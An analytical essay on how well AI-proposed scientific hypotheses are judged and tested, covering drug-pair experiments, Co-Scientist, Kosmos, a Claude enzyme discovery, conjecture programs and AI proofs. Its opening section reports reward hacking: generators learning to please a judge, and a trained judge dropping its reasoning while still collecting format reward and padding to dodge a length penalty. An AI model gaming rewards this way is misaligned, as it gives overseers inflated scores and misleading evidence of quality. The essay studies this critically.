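### When the generator learns to please the judge

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people rely on it for control. His example was monetary policy, but the same thing can happen to any feature that a judge rewards. Suppose good proposals usually name a precise mechanism and bad ones usually don't. A judge that rewards precise mechanisms will at first select good proposals. If developers then train a generator on the judge's scores, it will learn to name a precise mechanism every time, because that is easier than producing better ideas. The scores will rise, but a precise mechanism will no longer be evidence that a proposal is good.

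Selection alone causes a milder version of this. If a judge's scores have a correlation of 0.35 with quality and both follow a bell curve, the top-scoring idea out of a thousand will score about 3.2 standard deviations above average, but its expected quality will be only about 1.1 above. Choosing by score still helps, but the score greatly overstates the quality of the top idea. Training a generator on the scores is worse, because the generator can create ideas that score highly for reasons that were rare in the original batch.

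Tong and colleagues have built such a loop. Their idea generator produces several ideas at a time, their citation judge compares them in pairs, and training rewards the ideas that win most often. They report that the trained generator's ideas have higher potential impact than the original model's, but this assessment also comes from language models, and nobody has carried out the ideas. The improvement may be real, but the same result would appear if the generator had learned to write the kind of abstract that such judges rate highly.

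Mule and colleagues saw how readily a model exploits a reward when they trained a judge to explain its reasoning before answering. They rewarded it for correct answers in the right format. Partway through training, one version stopped giving any reasoning but still received the reward for format. When they added a penalty for short responses, it repeated the same three or four sentences. Another version sometimes justified its choice by calling one idea "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates. These faults were easy to spot by reading the output, but a generator that has learned to make its ideas sound promising may be harder to catch.

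This can happen even with a good judge. Wen and colleagues searched for superficial features that might sway their trained system and found 289 they could test, such as more complicated mathematics or a narrower purpose. On average, the system was right 81.3% of the time when the better idea had more of the feature and 68.5% when it had less. That is fairly robust for ideas that were not written to score well with the system. But Wen and colleagues also propose using it to train idea generators, and that training would reward a generator for finding the features that sway the system most.

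People can also exploit an AI judge. *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026) reports this weakness in tools for reviewing research. The judge in an automated research system may share it, and sometimes the system judges itself. Ding and colleagues cite the developers of ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, who found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell its correct results from flawed ones.

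A judge's measured accuracy therefore applies only to the kind of ideas it was tested on. If a team changes its generator, especially by training it on the judge's scores, the team needs to check the judge again against new experimental results.

### How much better than guessing?

Suppose a laboratory can test 20 of 100 hypotheses, ten of which are true. If it chooses at random, it will test two true ones on average. Now suppose a judge scores the hypotheses and, when shown one true and one false, picks the true one 64% of the time, about as well as Wen's system did on the pairs that experts struggled with. If the judge's scores follow bell curves, its top 20 will include about 3.5 true hypotheses on average. If it picks correctly 77% of the time, as trained judges did in their own field, its top 20 will include about 5.3.

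The better judge would more than double the number of discoveries from the same budget. But nearly half of the true hypotheses would still be among the 80 that the laboratory doesn't test, or about two-thirds with the weaker judge. Such judges are therefore more useful for deciding what to test first than what to discard.

Both accuracy figures come from machine learning, where models can train on thousands of past results and a new experiment may take only hours. There is much less evidence that experts or models can pick out good new hypotheses in biology. In the studies that compared expert judgement with results, unaided experts did about as well as guessing, and all the clear gains came from models that had learned from many earlier results or were predicting a specific number.

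## How have AI-proposed hypotheses fared when tested?

Outside machine learning, people have mostly tested AI-proposed hypotheses a few at a time. One success means little unless the reader knows how many hypotheses the system proposed, how many were tested, and how often other hypotheses would have passed the same tests. Published cases vary widely in how much of this information they include.

The history begins with Don Swanson, who proposed a link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome in 1986 without using AI. In 1989 Ralph DiGiacomo and colleagues published a double-blind trial in which 32 patients took either fish oil or olive oil. Among patients whose Raynaud's was not caused by another disease, five of eleven on fish oil had no attack when exposed to cold, compared with one of nine on olive oil. If fish oil had no effect, a difference at least this large in its favour would occur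 by chance about 12% of the time, so the trial supports Swanson's hypothesis only weakly. Swanson published just a handful of such links, including one between magnesium and migraine, so his record is easier to tally than that of a program that can produce thousands.

### Twelve drug pairs from GPT-4

In *Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models* (2025), Abdel-Rehim, Zenil and colleagues, including Ross King, asked GPT-4 for pairs of drugs that would harm MCF7, a line of breast cancer cells, but spare MCF10A, a line of non-cancerous breast cells. They tested all 12 pairs that GPT-4 proposed. Every drug was a treatment for some other condition, and they found none of the pairs in the cancer literature.

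A pair's score is roughly how many percentage points more it inhibited the cancer cells than the better of its two drugs did alone, averaged over many doses. GPT-4 also picked the controls, which were two pairs of cancer drugs and two pairs that it predicted would do nothing. The table gives part of GPT-4's reasoning for each pair.

| Pair | What one drug would contribute, according to GPT-4 | Score |
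|---|---|---|
| Itraconazole + atenolol | Atenolol reduces stress signals | 4.83 |
| Simvastatin + disulfiram | Simvastatin disrupts lipid rafts (patches of the cell membrane) | 3.29 |
| Dipyridamole + mebendazole | Dipyridamole raises a signalling molecule, cAMP | 2.49 |
| *Cancer drugs: doxorubicin + cyclophosphamide* | | 1.02 |
| Furosemide + mebendazole | Furosemide reduces sodium reabsorption | 0.72 |
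| Hydroxychloroquine + disulfiram | Hydroxychloroquine impairs the cell's recycling | 0.60 |
| Acarbose + itraconazole | Acarbose deprives cells of glucose | −1.36 |
| Sildenafil + disulfiram | Sildenafil raises another signalling molecule, cGMP | −1.63 |
| Allopurinol + chloroquine | Allopurinol lowers uric acid | −1.87 |
| Celecoxib + quinacrine | Celecoxib reduces inflammatory signals | −2.21 |
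| *Cancer drugs: fulvestrant + palbociclib* | | −2.59 |
| Memantine + niclosamide | Memantine reduces damage from glutamate | −2.61 |
| Cimetidine + disulfiram | Cimetidine reduces stomach acid | −3.06 |
| *Inactive pair: allopurinol + omeprazole* | | −3.85 |
| Atorvastatin + metronidazole | Atorvastatin disrupts lipid rafts | −4.84 |
| *Inactive pair: diphenhydramine + cetirizine* | | −9.25 |

Five of the 12 pairs scored above zero, and three beat both pairs of cancer drugs. The score measures what the second drug adds, not how well the pair kills cancer cells, so a higher score doesn't mean a pair is a better treatment. One of the cancer pairs scored lower than nine of GPT-4's pairs, although doctors use both of its drugs against breast cancer. The scoring software's developers suggest treating average scores between −10 and 10 as probably additive, not synergistic, and none of the 12 pairs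 scored above 10.

Pairs drawn at random from cheap, approved drugs would have been a more useful control. Without them, it is unclear whether five out of 12 is better than guessing. The inactive pairs are a poor substitute because GPT-4 chose them as pairs that should not work. Its choices were also inconsistent, with allopurinol appearing both in an inactive pair and in a pair it predicted would work.

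The group then gave GPT-4 a summary of the results and let it include cancer drugs. Three of its four new pairs scored above zero. This is weak evidence that GPT-4 learned from the results, because chance alone would produce an improvement at least this large about 28% of the time. GPT-4 could also now combine drugs that had each harmed the cancer cells, and two such drugs often do more together than either does alone, even if neither strengthens the other's effect.

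Abdel-Rehim and colleagues retested three of the pairs that had scored above zero, and all three scored above zero again, which suggests the scores were not just noise. The difference in scores between cancer cells and non-cancerous cells was less stable. Hydroxychloroquine with disulfiram first scored 3.51 points higher on the cancer cells than on the non-cancerous ones, but 1.86 points lower in the retest. When the group asked GPT-4 for further experiments, it suggested celecoxib with quinacrine, a pair it had already proposed and that had scored below zero.

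Abdel-Rehim and colleagues argue that some hallucinations, the unfounded statements that language models produce, can be useful hypotheses. An invented fact does harm when somebody relies on it, but an experiment can test a hypothesis whatever its source. For the highest-scoring pair, for example, GPT-4 wrote that itraconazole would disrupt the cancer cells' membranes. The drug does this to fungi by blocking the production of ergosterol, a substance that mammalian cells don't make. GPT-4 answered correctly when the group asked it directly whether mammalian cells make ergosterol, but it had not applied this fact in its proposal.

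A hypothesis can be true even if the reason given for it is wrong. Itraconazole also blocks a signalling pathway involved in some cancers, which GPT-4 mentioned in a later proposal, so the pair may have worked through that pathway instead. The group did not retest this pair, so its score could also be due to chance. Hallucinations are a useful source of hypotheses only if they succeed more often than random choices or lead to discoveries that random choices would not. The study can't show this because it did not include random pairs for comparison.

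### An answer that was partly in print

The best-known success of Google's Co-Scientist concerns pieces of DNA called cf-PICIs, which spread between bacteria. They make their own protein shells but need tails from phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, to get into new cells. José Penadés's group at Imperial College London asked Co-Scientist why the same kinds of cf-PICI turn up in many bacterial species. The group's unpublished experiments had already shown that the shells can attach to tails from many different phages, and that different tails give access to different bacteria. According to *Automating Pursuitworthiness*, the system's top-ranked hypothesis matched this finding, and some of the others in its top five gave the group new lines of research.

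Testing a system on an unpublished answer ensures that it hasn't read the answer, but Co-Scientist had read an important clue. New Scientist reported in March 2025 that the group had given the system their 2023 paper, whose title mentioned stealing phage tails. At the time, the researchers thought that cf-PICIs could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. They later discovered that cf-PICI shells can also pick up loose tails outside the cell. The magazine suggested that the system might have succeeded because it missed the supposed limit that had held the researchers back. Penadés said that all the pieces had been in print and the system had put them together.

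Swanson also combined published findings, which is valuable when nobody else has done it. But the 2023 paper left far fewer plausible answers, so the match is weaker evidence of the system's skill than it first appears. One question also can't show how often the system would be right. To measure that, many groups would have to pose questions whose answers they had not yet published, and report the misses as well as the matches.

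### Robin and Kosmos

In May 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation, announced Robin, a system of AI agents that search the literature and analyse data. FutureHouse applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin proposed helping cells behind the retina to clear away worn-out material from the eye's light sensors, and suggested drugs that might do this. Researchers tested ten of the drugs on cells in a dish. Robin analysed the results and picked out Y-27632, which blocks an enzyme called ROCK. In a second round of tests, the best result came from ripasudil, a ROCK inhibitor that doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma.

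Ding and colleagues point out that laboratory tests are a stronger check on systems like Robin than the model's own evaluation. Ripasudil blocks the same enzyme as the drug that had just worked, so it was not an independent second success. The comparison with untreated cells shows that the drug had an effect, but not that Robin chose better than a biologist or an ordinary screen of available drugs would have. A drug that helps cells in a dish also may not preserve a patient's sight.

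In November 2025, FutureHouse's spin-off Edison Scientific released Kosmos, which starts from a dataset and a broad goal, works for up to 12 hours, and writes reports that cite code or a paper for every statement. Independent scientists checked 102 statements from three reports and found 79.4% accurate. Accuracy was 85.5% for statements about data analysis and 82.1% for statements about the literature, but only 57.9% for those that combined evidence into an interpretation.

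Most hypotheses belong in that last category. It contained only 19 statements, so the true accuracy rate could plausibly be from about 36% to 77%. The scientists also checked the statements only against existing evidence, which is an easier test to pass than a new experiment.

Edison highlighted seven discoveries by Kosmos. Three matched findings from manuscripts that Kosmos had not seen while it worked, and four were new. We can't calculate a success rate from these seven, because people selected them from a much larger output. Edison said that Kosmos often pursues results that are statistically significant but scientifically irrelevant, and that Edison staff often run it several times on the same goal.

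### A repeating pattern in viral DNA

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced a discovery Claude made with "only high-level direction" from the company's scientists. Claude agents searched a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for unusual systems involving reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026), the agents ran for 21.5 hours without human input, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and filed 19 reports for people to read.

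One report described a reverse transcriptase found mainly in phages, with a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats beside it. The row looks somewhat like CRISPR, a bacterial defence system now used to edit genes. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026) notes that biologists already knew of the enzyme, so the new finding was its link to the repeats and the partner gene.

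The repeats are real, since anyone can count them in the sequence, but the evidence that they form a working system with the enzyme is incomplete. The row of repeats produces a set of distinct short RNAs. In published data from one phage, these made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection, which suggests that the repeats do something. But Anthropic had not shown that the enzyme is active or acts on these RNAs, and as of October 2026 nobody knew what the system does.

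An accidental repeat beside one of about 200,000 groups of enzymes would not be surprising. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe a family of enzymes with such repeats, which is harder to explain by chance. The family is still weaker evidence than the same number of independent cases, because related viruses can inherit one accidental repeat from a common ancestor.

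Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, objected that the system was not new. According to the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog, yapay zekayı eğittiğinden*, Mestre's team had studied it for four years without publishing and had regularly used Claude in its research for the last three. Anthropic replied that it knew of no published description of the system, that Claude had not trained on users' input, and that its biologists had no access to records of that input.

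Mestre told CNN that the two groups had "essentially the same finding". Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and that he thinks it more plausible that people guided the search more than the company implied. Another biologist, Ilya Finkelstein, noted that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

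This dispute is about who found the pattern and how much help Claude had. If Claude found the pattern independently, Mestre's work makes it more likely that the pattern is meaningful, because two separate searches found it. If information from Copenhagen reached the model, the two findings count as little more than one. Yoon and colleagues trace Claude's recognition of the repeats to internal signals that respond to repeated DNA, which is evidence that it detected them in the sequence itself, though earlier knowledge could still have made them seem worth reporting.

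### The missing denominator

Of these AI cases, only the breast cancer study gives a result for every hypothesis in a batch. The others are closer to success stories, which are weak evidence of how often a system succeeds. Suppose 200 laboratories each test one hypothesis from an AI system and announce only the successes. A good system that is right 30% of the time would produce about 60 announcements. A poor one that is right 3% of the time would produce about six, with a 99.8% chance of at least one. A reader who sees a few impressive results can't tell which system produced them without knowing that there were 200 attempts.

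Failed hypotheses can go unreported even when nobody is hiding them. A laboratory that drops an idea after a week has little reason to write it up, and a company has even less reason to advertise its product's mistakes. Ding and colleagues warn that a system's claim may rest on one result selected afterwards from many attempts. In their survey of mostly computational systems, nine had run the full research cycle in a closed loop, but only one had external validation of its results inside that loop, and it predated language-model agents. *Automating Pursuitworthiness* adds that the models also learn from a filtered record, because the literature contains the research people completed and published, not all the ideas they considered.

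Even when a report gives the number of tests, people may have chosen which hypotheses to test. In the leukaemia work with Co-Scientist, specialists picked five of 30 drugs to test, and three of the five inhibited the cancer cells. That success rate reflects the specialists' choices as well as the system's proposals.

King's group showed that complete reporting is possible with an earlier robot scientist, Adam, which recorded its hypotheses and their origins in a form that other programs could read. In 2009 the group reported that Adam had tested 20 hypotheses about which yeast genes code for certain enzymes and had confirmed 12 at the 5% level. If all 20 had been false, about one would have been confirmed by chance. However, Adam worked with a formal model of yeast metabolism, so we can infer little from its record about language models that can propose anything.

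Even when every attempt is counted, the success rate is uncertain if people disagree about which attempts succeeded. In 2023, researchers reported that A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in California, had made 41 of the 58 new materials it attempted. Other chemists then questioned whether its software had correctly identified the products.

The most informative recent numbers come from protein design, where each proposal is a molecule rather than a general hypothesis. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* reports that 40% of one Claude model's designs for binding a protein called RBX1 succeeded, compared with 3.7% of human entries in an earlier competition. These rates count failed designs as well as successes and allow a comparison with humans, but the two sets of designs came from separate trials, and an open competition may attract many weak entries.

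The known successes may also come disproportionately from fields where hypotheses can be tested quickly. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* says that most recent AI discoveries have come from areas where verification is relatively fast, such as mathematics. This could happen even if AI hypotheses were equally good in every field, because results from fields with slower tests would not be in yet.

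### When people follow the recommendations

Even a complete record would leave a problem that Donal Khosrowi describes in *Automating Pursuitworthiness*. Some AI systems predict which topics scientists will study, or recommend what they should study next. Developers often test these systems by having them predict research that people have already done. The systems can't have influenced that research, so a correct prediction shows that a system has learned something about how scientists choose topics, or about the world.

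If a system predicts that scientists will study a topic, and fifty groups take it up because the system recommended it, the prediction comes true whether or not the topic was worth studying. Philosophers call such predictions performative, because they help to cause what they predict. For example, a forecast that a bank will run out of money can come true by making customers withdraw their savings. A prediction can also prevent what it predicts, as when scientists avoid a recommended topic because they expect too much competition.

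Khosrowi distinguishes five effects that a system might have on research:

- **Acceleration:** scientists do worthwhile research sooner than they otherwise would have.
- **Expansion:** they pursue good ideas that they would not have considered without the system.
- **Misdirection:** they take up poor ideas because the system recommends them.
- **Foreclosure:** they neglect good ideas that they would have pursued on their own.
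- **Prevention:** they avoid poor ideas that they would otherwise have pursued.

The same rate of correct predictions is consistent with any mixture of these. To tell them apart, researchers have to estimate what scientists would have done without the system, which Khosrowi thinks may require sophisticated experiments. Foreclosure is especially hard to detect because nobody made the discoveries it prevented.

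The argument is strongest for measures such as citations or the number of groups working on a topic. It is weaker for laboratory tests. Liver cells respond to vorinostat in the same way whoever suggested it, so the result is still evidence about the drug. But the result does not show that testing the system's suggestion was a better use of the laboratory's money than testing the scientists' own choice, since nobody knows what they would have chosen.

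AI recommendations can also distort the experimental record if many groups follow the same one, because a false hypothesis that is tested many times is more likely to pass at least once by chance. If journals publish only the successes, a popular system will seem right more often than an ignored one with equally good hypotheses.

### Did anything recorded beforehand mark out the successes?

The breast cancer study gives the best evidence on whether successful hypotheses can be recognized before testing, because GPT-4 wrote a reason for every drug pair in advance. The wording did not distinguish the successful pairs, since all 12 reasons have nearly the same form, in which one drug's effect "may enhance" the other's, and none is noticeably more confident than the rest. The order of GPT-4's list did not help either. The five pairs that scored above zero were numbers 1, 4, 9, 11 and 12, although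 nobody had asked GPT-4 to put the best first. Co-Scientist did rank the phage-tail hypothesis first, but that is only one case.

The proposed mechanisms did not predict the scores any better. GPT-4 proposed that a statin would disrupt lipid rafts in two of the pairs, one with the second-highest score and one with the lowest. It also made the same mistake about itraconazole and cell membranes in two pairs, one with the highest score and one with a score below zero.

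A biologist could also have found faults in the reasons for three other pairs. Cimetidine reduces stomach acid, furosemide acts on the kidney and acarbose slows digestion in the gut, but a dish of breast cells has none of these organs. Counting the itraconazole mistake, four pairs had an obviously faulty reason. Two of those four scored above zero, compared with three of the other eight. Twelve pairs are far too few to show that sound reasons don't matter, but choosing pairs by the soundness of their reasons would not have helped here.

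Proposals that build on an earlier measurement may be more promising. GPT-4's second batch did better than its first, and Robin proposed ripasudil after another ROCK inhibitor had worked. This makes sense because such proposals start with evidence from the same cells and the same test. But GPT-4's improvement could be due to chance, and proposals close to a known success are less likely to lead to a surprising discovery.

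The clearest difference is in the Kosmos reports, where 84% of the statements about data or literature were accurate, compared with 58% of the interpretations. A gap this large would be unusual by chance, although statements from the same report are not fully independent. Readers can tell the two kinds of statement apart before checking them, so they have reason to check the interpretations first, but this distinction doesn't show which interpretations are right.

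Finding a feature that predicts success would require much larger trials. If a feature doubled a hypothesis's chance of success from 20% to 40%, a laboratory would need to test about 80 hypotheses with the feature and 80 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Abdel-Rehim and colleagues tested 16 drug pairs in all.

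## What changes when a conjecture can be checked cheaply?

A computer can test a conjecture about whole numbers on a million cases in seconds, and one counterexample refutes it. A computer can also check a proof written in a suitable formal language. Mathematics therefore shows which difficulties remain when testing takes almost no effort. Programs have proposed mathematical conjectures since the 1970s, and their designers soon found that most true statements are not worth knowing.

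### Early programs and their filters

Douglas Lenat described one of the first such programs, AM, in his 1976 doctoral thesis at Stanford. AM started with about 115 simple concepts, mostly about sets, and roughly 250 rules of thumb for building new concepts, finding examples and judging what deserved attention. Each concept had a numerical worth, and AM always worked on the task with the highest score. One rule was to look at extreme cases. AM applied it to divisors and picked out the numbers with very few of them, which led it to the prime numbers. AM could not prove anything, but it also conjectured that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as Christian Goldbach had in 1742.

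It is unclear how much the scores contributed to AM's success. In 1984 Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna objected that Lenat's account did not match the program, and that some rules were so specialised that they seemed designed for the discoveries they produced. The same year, Lenat and John Seely Brown attributed AM's success to the way it stored concepts, as short programs in Lisp. That language is close enough to mathematics that a small change to one meaningful concept often produced another. On either account, AM's success does not show that its scores could be used to identify interesting ideas in unfamiliar areas.

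Simon Colton's program HR, from the late 1990s, used measures that are easier to inspect. They included:

- **Applicability:** the share of known objects that a concept covers.
- **Complexity:** the number of steps HR needed to build the concept.
- **Novelty:** how few other concepts sort the objects in the same way.
- **Surprisingness:** for a conjecture linking two concepts, how little their definitions have in common.

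The user chose the weights for HR's scores. One of HR's concepts was a number divisible by the count of its divisors. For example, 9 has three divisors and is divisible by 3. Sixteen of the first hundred numbers qualify, so the concept's applicability score is 0.16. "Even prime" covers only the number 2 and scores 0.01. HR conjectured that all the odd examples of the first concept are squares. This is true, because an odd number can't be divisible by an even one, and only squares have an odd number of divisors. Colton later learned that two mathematicians had defined these numbers in 1990. HR's novelty score could not have shown that the concept was already known, because it compared concepts only with HR's other concepts.

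### The Dalmatian rule

Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti, begun in the 1980s, proposed inequalities about graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Its Dalmatian rule keeps a new inequality only if it holds for every graph in the database and gives a tighter bound than all earlier ones for at least one of those graphs.

Suppose the program is searching for lower bounds on a graph's independence number, the size of the largest group of points with no line between any two. The distance between two points is the smallest number of lines on a route between them. The diameter is the greatest distance between any two points, and the radius is the distance from the most central point to the point farthest from it. A leaf is a point with only one line.

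| Graph | Independence number | Most lines at one point | Average distance | Radius | Half the diameter | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Path of four points | 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Ring of five points | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Star with four arms | 4 | 4 | 1.6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The program checks the candidates from left to right. It rejects "most lines at one point" because it fails on the triangle, and keeps average distance as the first bound that fits. It also keeps the radius, which does better on the path and the ring. Half the diameter fits every graph too, but the program rejects it because it never beats the other two bounds. Half the diameter can't exceed the radius in any graph, so the bound is true but adds nothing. The program keeps the number of leaves because it does much better on the star.

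The best bound now equals the independence number for all four graphs, so the program can't accept another bound until someone adds a graph. Two points joined by a line would be a good choice. Both points are leaves, but the independence number is 1, so the leaves bound is false and the program would drop that bound.

The rule is simple and doesn't require scoring how interesting a conjecture is, but its results depend on the database and the order of the candidates. The program would have rejected the average distance bound if it had come last. Yet Graffiti did propose that bound, and Fan Chung published a proof of it in 1988.

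### The Ramanujan Machine

The Ramanujan Machine, which Gal Raayoni, Ido Kaminer and colleagues described in 2021, looks for formulas for constants such as π and e. One of its methods calculates a few digits of many simple expressions containing a constant, does the same for many continued fractions (fractions nested inside fractions), and looks for matches. It then computes more digits of each match and discards those that stop agreeing. One formula it found was

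e = 3 − 1/(4 − 2/(5 − 3/(6 − 4/(7 − …))))

Cutting this off after each successive whole number gives 3, 2.75, 2.7222, 2.7188 and 2.7183, while e is 2.71828…

A few matching digits are weak evidence after a large search, but here computing more digits takes almost no effort, whereas a physicist studying Koide's formula had to wait years for a better measurement. Checking ten more digits would eliminate all but about one in ten billion accidental matches, though no number of matching digits is a proof.

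The main complaint about the Ramanujan Machine was that the first formulas its developers announced were true but added little. In 2019 the number theorist Frank Calegari argued that these formulas were already known or followed easily from known ones.

Suppose a program produces 10,000 conjectures, of which 2,000 are true and only ten of those would interest specialists. A perfect checker removes the 8,000 false ones, but if each true conjecture takes half an hour to understand, reading them all to find the ten takes 1,000 hours. A filter for interest that kept nine of the ten and 5% of the other 1,990 would cut this to about 54 hours.

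### Proofs in 2026

AI systems now both propose and prove conjectures. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers fully solved 63% of the problems and settled special cases of another 27%. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. That many failures would be expensive in a laboratory, but here each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing.

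About 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check that every step follows from the ones before. A Lean proof can be too long for anyone to read. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) recounts that on November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in a four-page note a proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with Claude. The hypothesis concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, and many mathematicians considered it their most important open problem. Alpöge published a Lean archive of 17 million lines the same day. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days. An article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026), reports that independent researchers and the Lean community have confirmed the result.

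People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. Lean's natural numbers start at zero, so subtracting 1 from 0 gives 0. The claim that (n − 1) + 1 = n for every natural number is therefore false in Lean, because it fails when n is 0, although it is true in ordinary arithmetic. A program could use a quirk like this to refute a badly translated conjecture without answering the original question. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after OpenAI's release, nobody had confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems. But this check can be short. One of the results, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, has a 199-page proof, but its formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition.

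*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people with heavy AI assistance, have solved dozens of open problems within a few months, which has no precedent in the history of science. Most of the 372 results in OpenAI's release were general proofs. Only 78, about a fifth, were counterexamples, which might seem the easiest results for a machine to find because it can try many candidates and check each one.

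These results show that AI can answer hard questions, but they are weaker evidence that it can choose good ones. Mathematicians had already judged the famous open problems to be interesting, whereas AM and HR had no such judgment to rely on. People also often did a good deal of work to make the questions precise. For example, Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of problems and stated some of them ambiguously. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes how Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects them, worked out the most sensible version of each.

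The number theorist Peter Sarnak has proposed a test that comes closer to measuring whether a machine can develop the ideas around a problem for itself. As *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes it, a theorem prover would have to decide the Ramanujan conjecture from its elementary statement, without outside data or theory. Pierre Deligne proved it in the 1970s using theory that people had built over decades.

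### Tao on solving problems and understanding them

Besides solving problems, mathematicians want to develop theories, understand the world, train students and create work of lasting beauty. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) argues that progress on one of these aims used to bring progress on the others. A hard problem might lead to a new technique, then a community that used it, and eventually textbooks. The number of problems solved was therefore a fair proxy for progress on the other aims. Tao expects the proxy to fail if AI companies pursue it too hard, as Goodhart's law suggests.

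Tao starts with the goal "solve as many problems as possible" and repeatedly revises it. That goal would reward wrong proofs, so the proofs must also be verified. A verified proof may be one nobody understands, so it also needs a clear explanation. Other mathematicians then have to absorb the result and use it in their own work. Finally, the important results have to become part of the standard theory, often with a better proof than the first. AI speeds up solving and verification the most, so Tao expects proofs to pile up at the later stages. The Erdős website already has dozens of AI proofs, and no expert has volunteered to vouch for a substantial number of them.

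Better AI writing may not solve this. Tao notes that a human author tends to slow down or apologise at the difficult steps, which shows readers where to concentrate. A very polished proof can make the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones. Even if a computer had verified the proof, Tao would not publish a result unless its authors could give a clear, expert-level talk about it.

Some mathematicians would reject this rule. *Navigating the AI crisis* (2026) acknowledges that some colleagues value truth above any other goal, and for them mathematics can flourish as long as someone or something produces true results. A practical objection is that an unread proof may still lead to more theorems if AI systems can build on each other's proofs. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) is confident that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 of OpenAI's results would find new uses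 for them, but adds that people could leave the understanding and applying to AI. Tao's argument is therefore stronger as a claim about what people would lose than as a prediction that progress would slow.

There is already some evidence that the aims can conflict. Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), says that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it before the original project has reached its potential. Researchers may respond by keeping promising questions to themselves, so getting answers faster could reduce the supply of good questions.

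### Theoretical physics

Some of theoretical physics is as easy to check as mathematics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research problems from specialists. A typical problem would take a leading expert about a day, and each answer is a number or expression that is hard to guess. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50, for less than $3 each on average.

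The solutions used to check an AI's answers can also be wrong. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, reports that Astra at first seemed to have solved nearly 90% of the problems on a physics test. When the researchers showed it the human solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, it found subtle errors in those solutions instead. Other physics tests have had the same problem. Sous (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found that an earlier model's score on one of them rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after experts corrected wrong answers and repaired or removed flawed questions.

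Chandra and colleagues call their problems "turn-the-crank" research because each one extends a known result with known techniques. One problem was to adapt an existing calculation for a five-dimensional spacetime to four dimensions. They note that AI agents have not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics on their own. Before there is an answer to check, a physicist has to construct a theory, ask the right questions of it and turn those questions into calculations. Sous (2026), in *Is Physics Dead?*, gives the example of Robert Laughlin, who in 1983 explained a strange effect in a sheet of electrons by guessing the mathematical form of their joint state. Experimenters had already measured the effect, so other physicists could compare the guess with data.

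Theories of quantum gravity, which try to combine gravity with quantum mechanics, usually lack such data. Observing quantum effects in gravity would take machines far beyond present technology. Huxiu's *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026) reports that some researchers have used GPT-6 Astra to work out new proposals, which neither an experiment nor a computer can confirm. A computer could check the proposals' algebra, and physicists could reject a proposal that contradicts itself or established physics. But many incompatible theories might pass those checks, and AI makes it easier to produce more of them. The number of papers in arXiv's main category for high-energy theory was about 30% higher in the first ten months of 2026 than a year earlier.

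*Solving an open problem in theoretical physics using AI-assisted discovery* (Woodruff, 2026) describes a system that used automatic numerical checks to find exact formulas for the gravitational waves from cosmic strings, which are hypothetical threads of energy left over from the early universe. The checks support the formulas, but they don't show that cosmic strings exist, and nobody has ever observed one.

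### How much judgement is left?

When a field has a trustworthy checker, people's judgement of whether a particular argument is correct matters much less. An expert's first impression of a proof counts for little once Lean has accepted it and people have read the statement. But someone still has to build the checker. The research group Epoch AI has programs that check proposed answers to a set of open problems, and says both the problems and the programs take a lot of work to create. Left to Solve, a website where anyone can direct an AI agent at a conjecture, listed 57,410 open problems, but only 1,939 of them had a statement in Lean.

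What is worth proving is still a matter of judgement, and the modern methods for judging it resemble AM's scores more than Lean's checks. Epoch AI sorts its problems into tiers of significance by asking mathematicians, according to *About FrontierMath*. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) has language models compare problems in pairs and combines their choices into a ranking. Fame is one of the criteria, so the ranking partly repeats what people already think. Each problem's position comes with a range of uncertainty, but the range covers only the comparisons and can't show whether the models are right about importance.

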